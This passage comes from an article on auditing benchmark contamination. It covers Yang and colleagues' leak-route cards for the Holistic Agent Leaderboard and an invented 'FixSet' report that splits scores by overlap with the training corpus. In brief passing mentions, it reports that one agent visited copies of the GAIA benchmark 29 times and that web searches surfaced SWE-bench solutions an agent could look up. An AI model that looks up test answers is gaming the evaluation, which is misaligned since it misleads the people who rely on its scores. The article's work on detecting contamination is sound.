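Yang and colleagues use such a label in their October 2026 audit of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They filled in a card for each of the nine benchmark setups, with a separate label for training, lookup during the test and the harness. There are four possible labels:

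- **Open** means that every condition for exposure is met, or that a leak is confirmed.
- **Partial** means that there is evidence for at least one of the conditions, but not for the whole route.
- **Closed** means that complete evidence rules the route out.
- **Unknown** means that there isn't enough evidence either way.

There are four conditions for training: the tasks are public, the solutions are public, the solutions can be matched to the tasks, and the dates allow the material to have entered the model's training data. Eight of the nine setups met the first three, but the dates were unknown for all nine, so every setup was "partial" for training. The table shows four of the cards.

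| Benchmark | Training | Lookup during the test | Harness | Confirmed leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Partial | Open | Unknown | Not established |
| SciCode | Partial | Open | Open | Harness, current version |
| USACO | Partial | Open | Open | Harness, older version |
| ScienceAgentBench | Partial | Partial | Partial | None within the audit's scope |

A separate column for confirmed leaks distinguishes them from cases where a leak was only possible. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran 40 web searches covering 20 of the tasks. In 35 of the searches, the first ten results included a page linked to the task. Seven searches led directly to the solution, and another 23 led to part of it or part of the way to it. An agent with web access could have found the same pages, but the experiment doesn't show that any agent did.

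The labels also apply only to a particular setup. The leaderboard's records show that one agent visited copies of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, 29 times. Yang and colleagues audited GAIA with a different agent, so they marked confirmed leaks as "not established" on that card.

An overlap percentage can't reveal harness leaks like those in SciCode and USACO, but it is much more informative than the card about the training route. The card gives all nine setups the same label, whether a corpus contains five of a benchmark's solutions or all of them. The card also depends more on judgment. Two of the researchers separately made 117 assessments of the evidence and agreed on 90 (77%) before resolving their differences.

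None of the 27 labels was "closed", so the cards don't identify any setup as safe from any of the three routes. An auditor might be able to label the lookup route "closed" if a benchmark keeps complete logs and blocks network access while the model works, as a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro could. The training route is harder to label "closed" because a search can miss reworded solutions.

Yang and colleagues don't combine the labels into a single score. This seems right, because blocking network access doesn't stop a model from using a solution it learned in training.

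### An example report

A useful report would combine an overlap figure with the labels for the other two routes and give scores for familiar and novel tasks. The example below is for FixSet, an invented benchmark of 400 bug fixes in public projects. Every gold patch in it has at least 13 words.

| Entry | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Training cutoff | March 31, 2026 |
| Corpus searched | All pretraining and fine-tuning data |
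| Filtering before training | Files with FixSet's canary string removed |
| Measure | Share of the gold patch's words that lie in a 13-word run found in the corpus |
| Who ran the search | The developer, with a third party's script |
| Control passages found | 97 of 100 |
| Gold patches with overlap of at least 80% | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Issue texts with overlap of at least 80% | 260 of 400 (65%) |
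| Reworded copies | Not searched |
| Lookup during the test | Closed: network blocked, complete logs |
| Harness | Unknown: prompts not audited |
| Results and overlap for each task | Published with task IDs |

The second part gives the model's scores, with one attempt per task:

| Overlap of the gold patch | Tasks | Solved | Score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% or more | 120 | 90 | 75% | 67% to 83% |
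| 20% to under 80% | 80 | 52 | 65% | 55% to 75% |
| Under 20% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 48% to 62% |
| All tasks | 400 | 252 | 63% | 58% to 68% |

The model scored 20 points higher on the most familiar tasks than on the least familiar ones, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 30 points. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the familiar tasks may also be easier. If the report gave only the total score of 63% and the overlap of 30%, readers couldn't distinguish this model from one that scored 63% in every familiarity band.

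Issue texts need a separate figure because the 65% could easily alarm readers. For more than half of those 260 tasks, the corpus contains a match for the bug report but no close match for the fix. The row for reworded copies limits what readers can conclude from the 55%, because the corpus may contain reworded solutions to some of the 200 "novel" tasks.

The intervals treat the tasks as independent, so they are too narrow if many tasks come from the same few projects. Other people can use the published results for each task to correct for this, compare familiar and novel tasks of similar difficulty, or choose different bands.

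If a closed model's developer publishes nothing, an outsider could still fill in the total score and the labels for lookup and the harness, but would have to enter "unknown" in the rows that depend on the corpus.
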